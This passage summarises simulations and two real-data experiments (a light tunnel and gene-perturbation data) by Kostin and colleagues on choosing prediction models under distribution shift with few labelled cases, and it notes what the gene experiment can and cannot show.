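Kostin and colleagues simulated this example with only four or eight labelled cases. The procedure used the full model when the shift was small and the stable blanket when it was large. With four cases and a medium shift, the procedure did worse than the stable blanket, especially when the candidate list was long, but the gap was much smaller with eight cases.

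They also ran two tests on real measurements and present them as support for the theory. The first used the light tunnel that Kühne and colleagues also studied, with three training environments and a new one the experimenters created by intervening. The candidates were the feature sets that passed a stability test in the training environments. The tunnel is a physical system with real sensors, but the shift is exactly the kind of intervention the theory describes.

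The second experiment involved predicting the activity of one gene from nine others, in cells where researchers had disturbed particular genes. Many unrecorded variables affect these genes, and no feature set passed the stability test. Kostin and colleagues therefore used all 512 subsets of the nine genes as candidates, so the procedure used no causal knowledge. The experiment can show that a few labelled cases help to choose between models, but not that knowing the causes helps.
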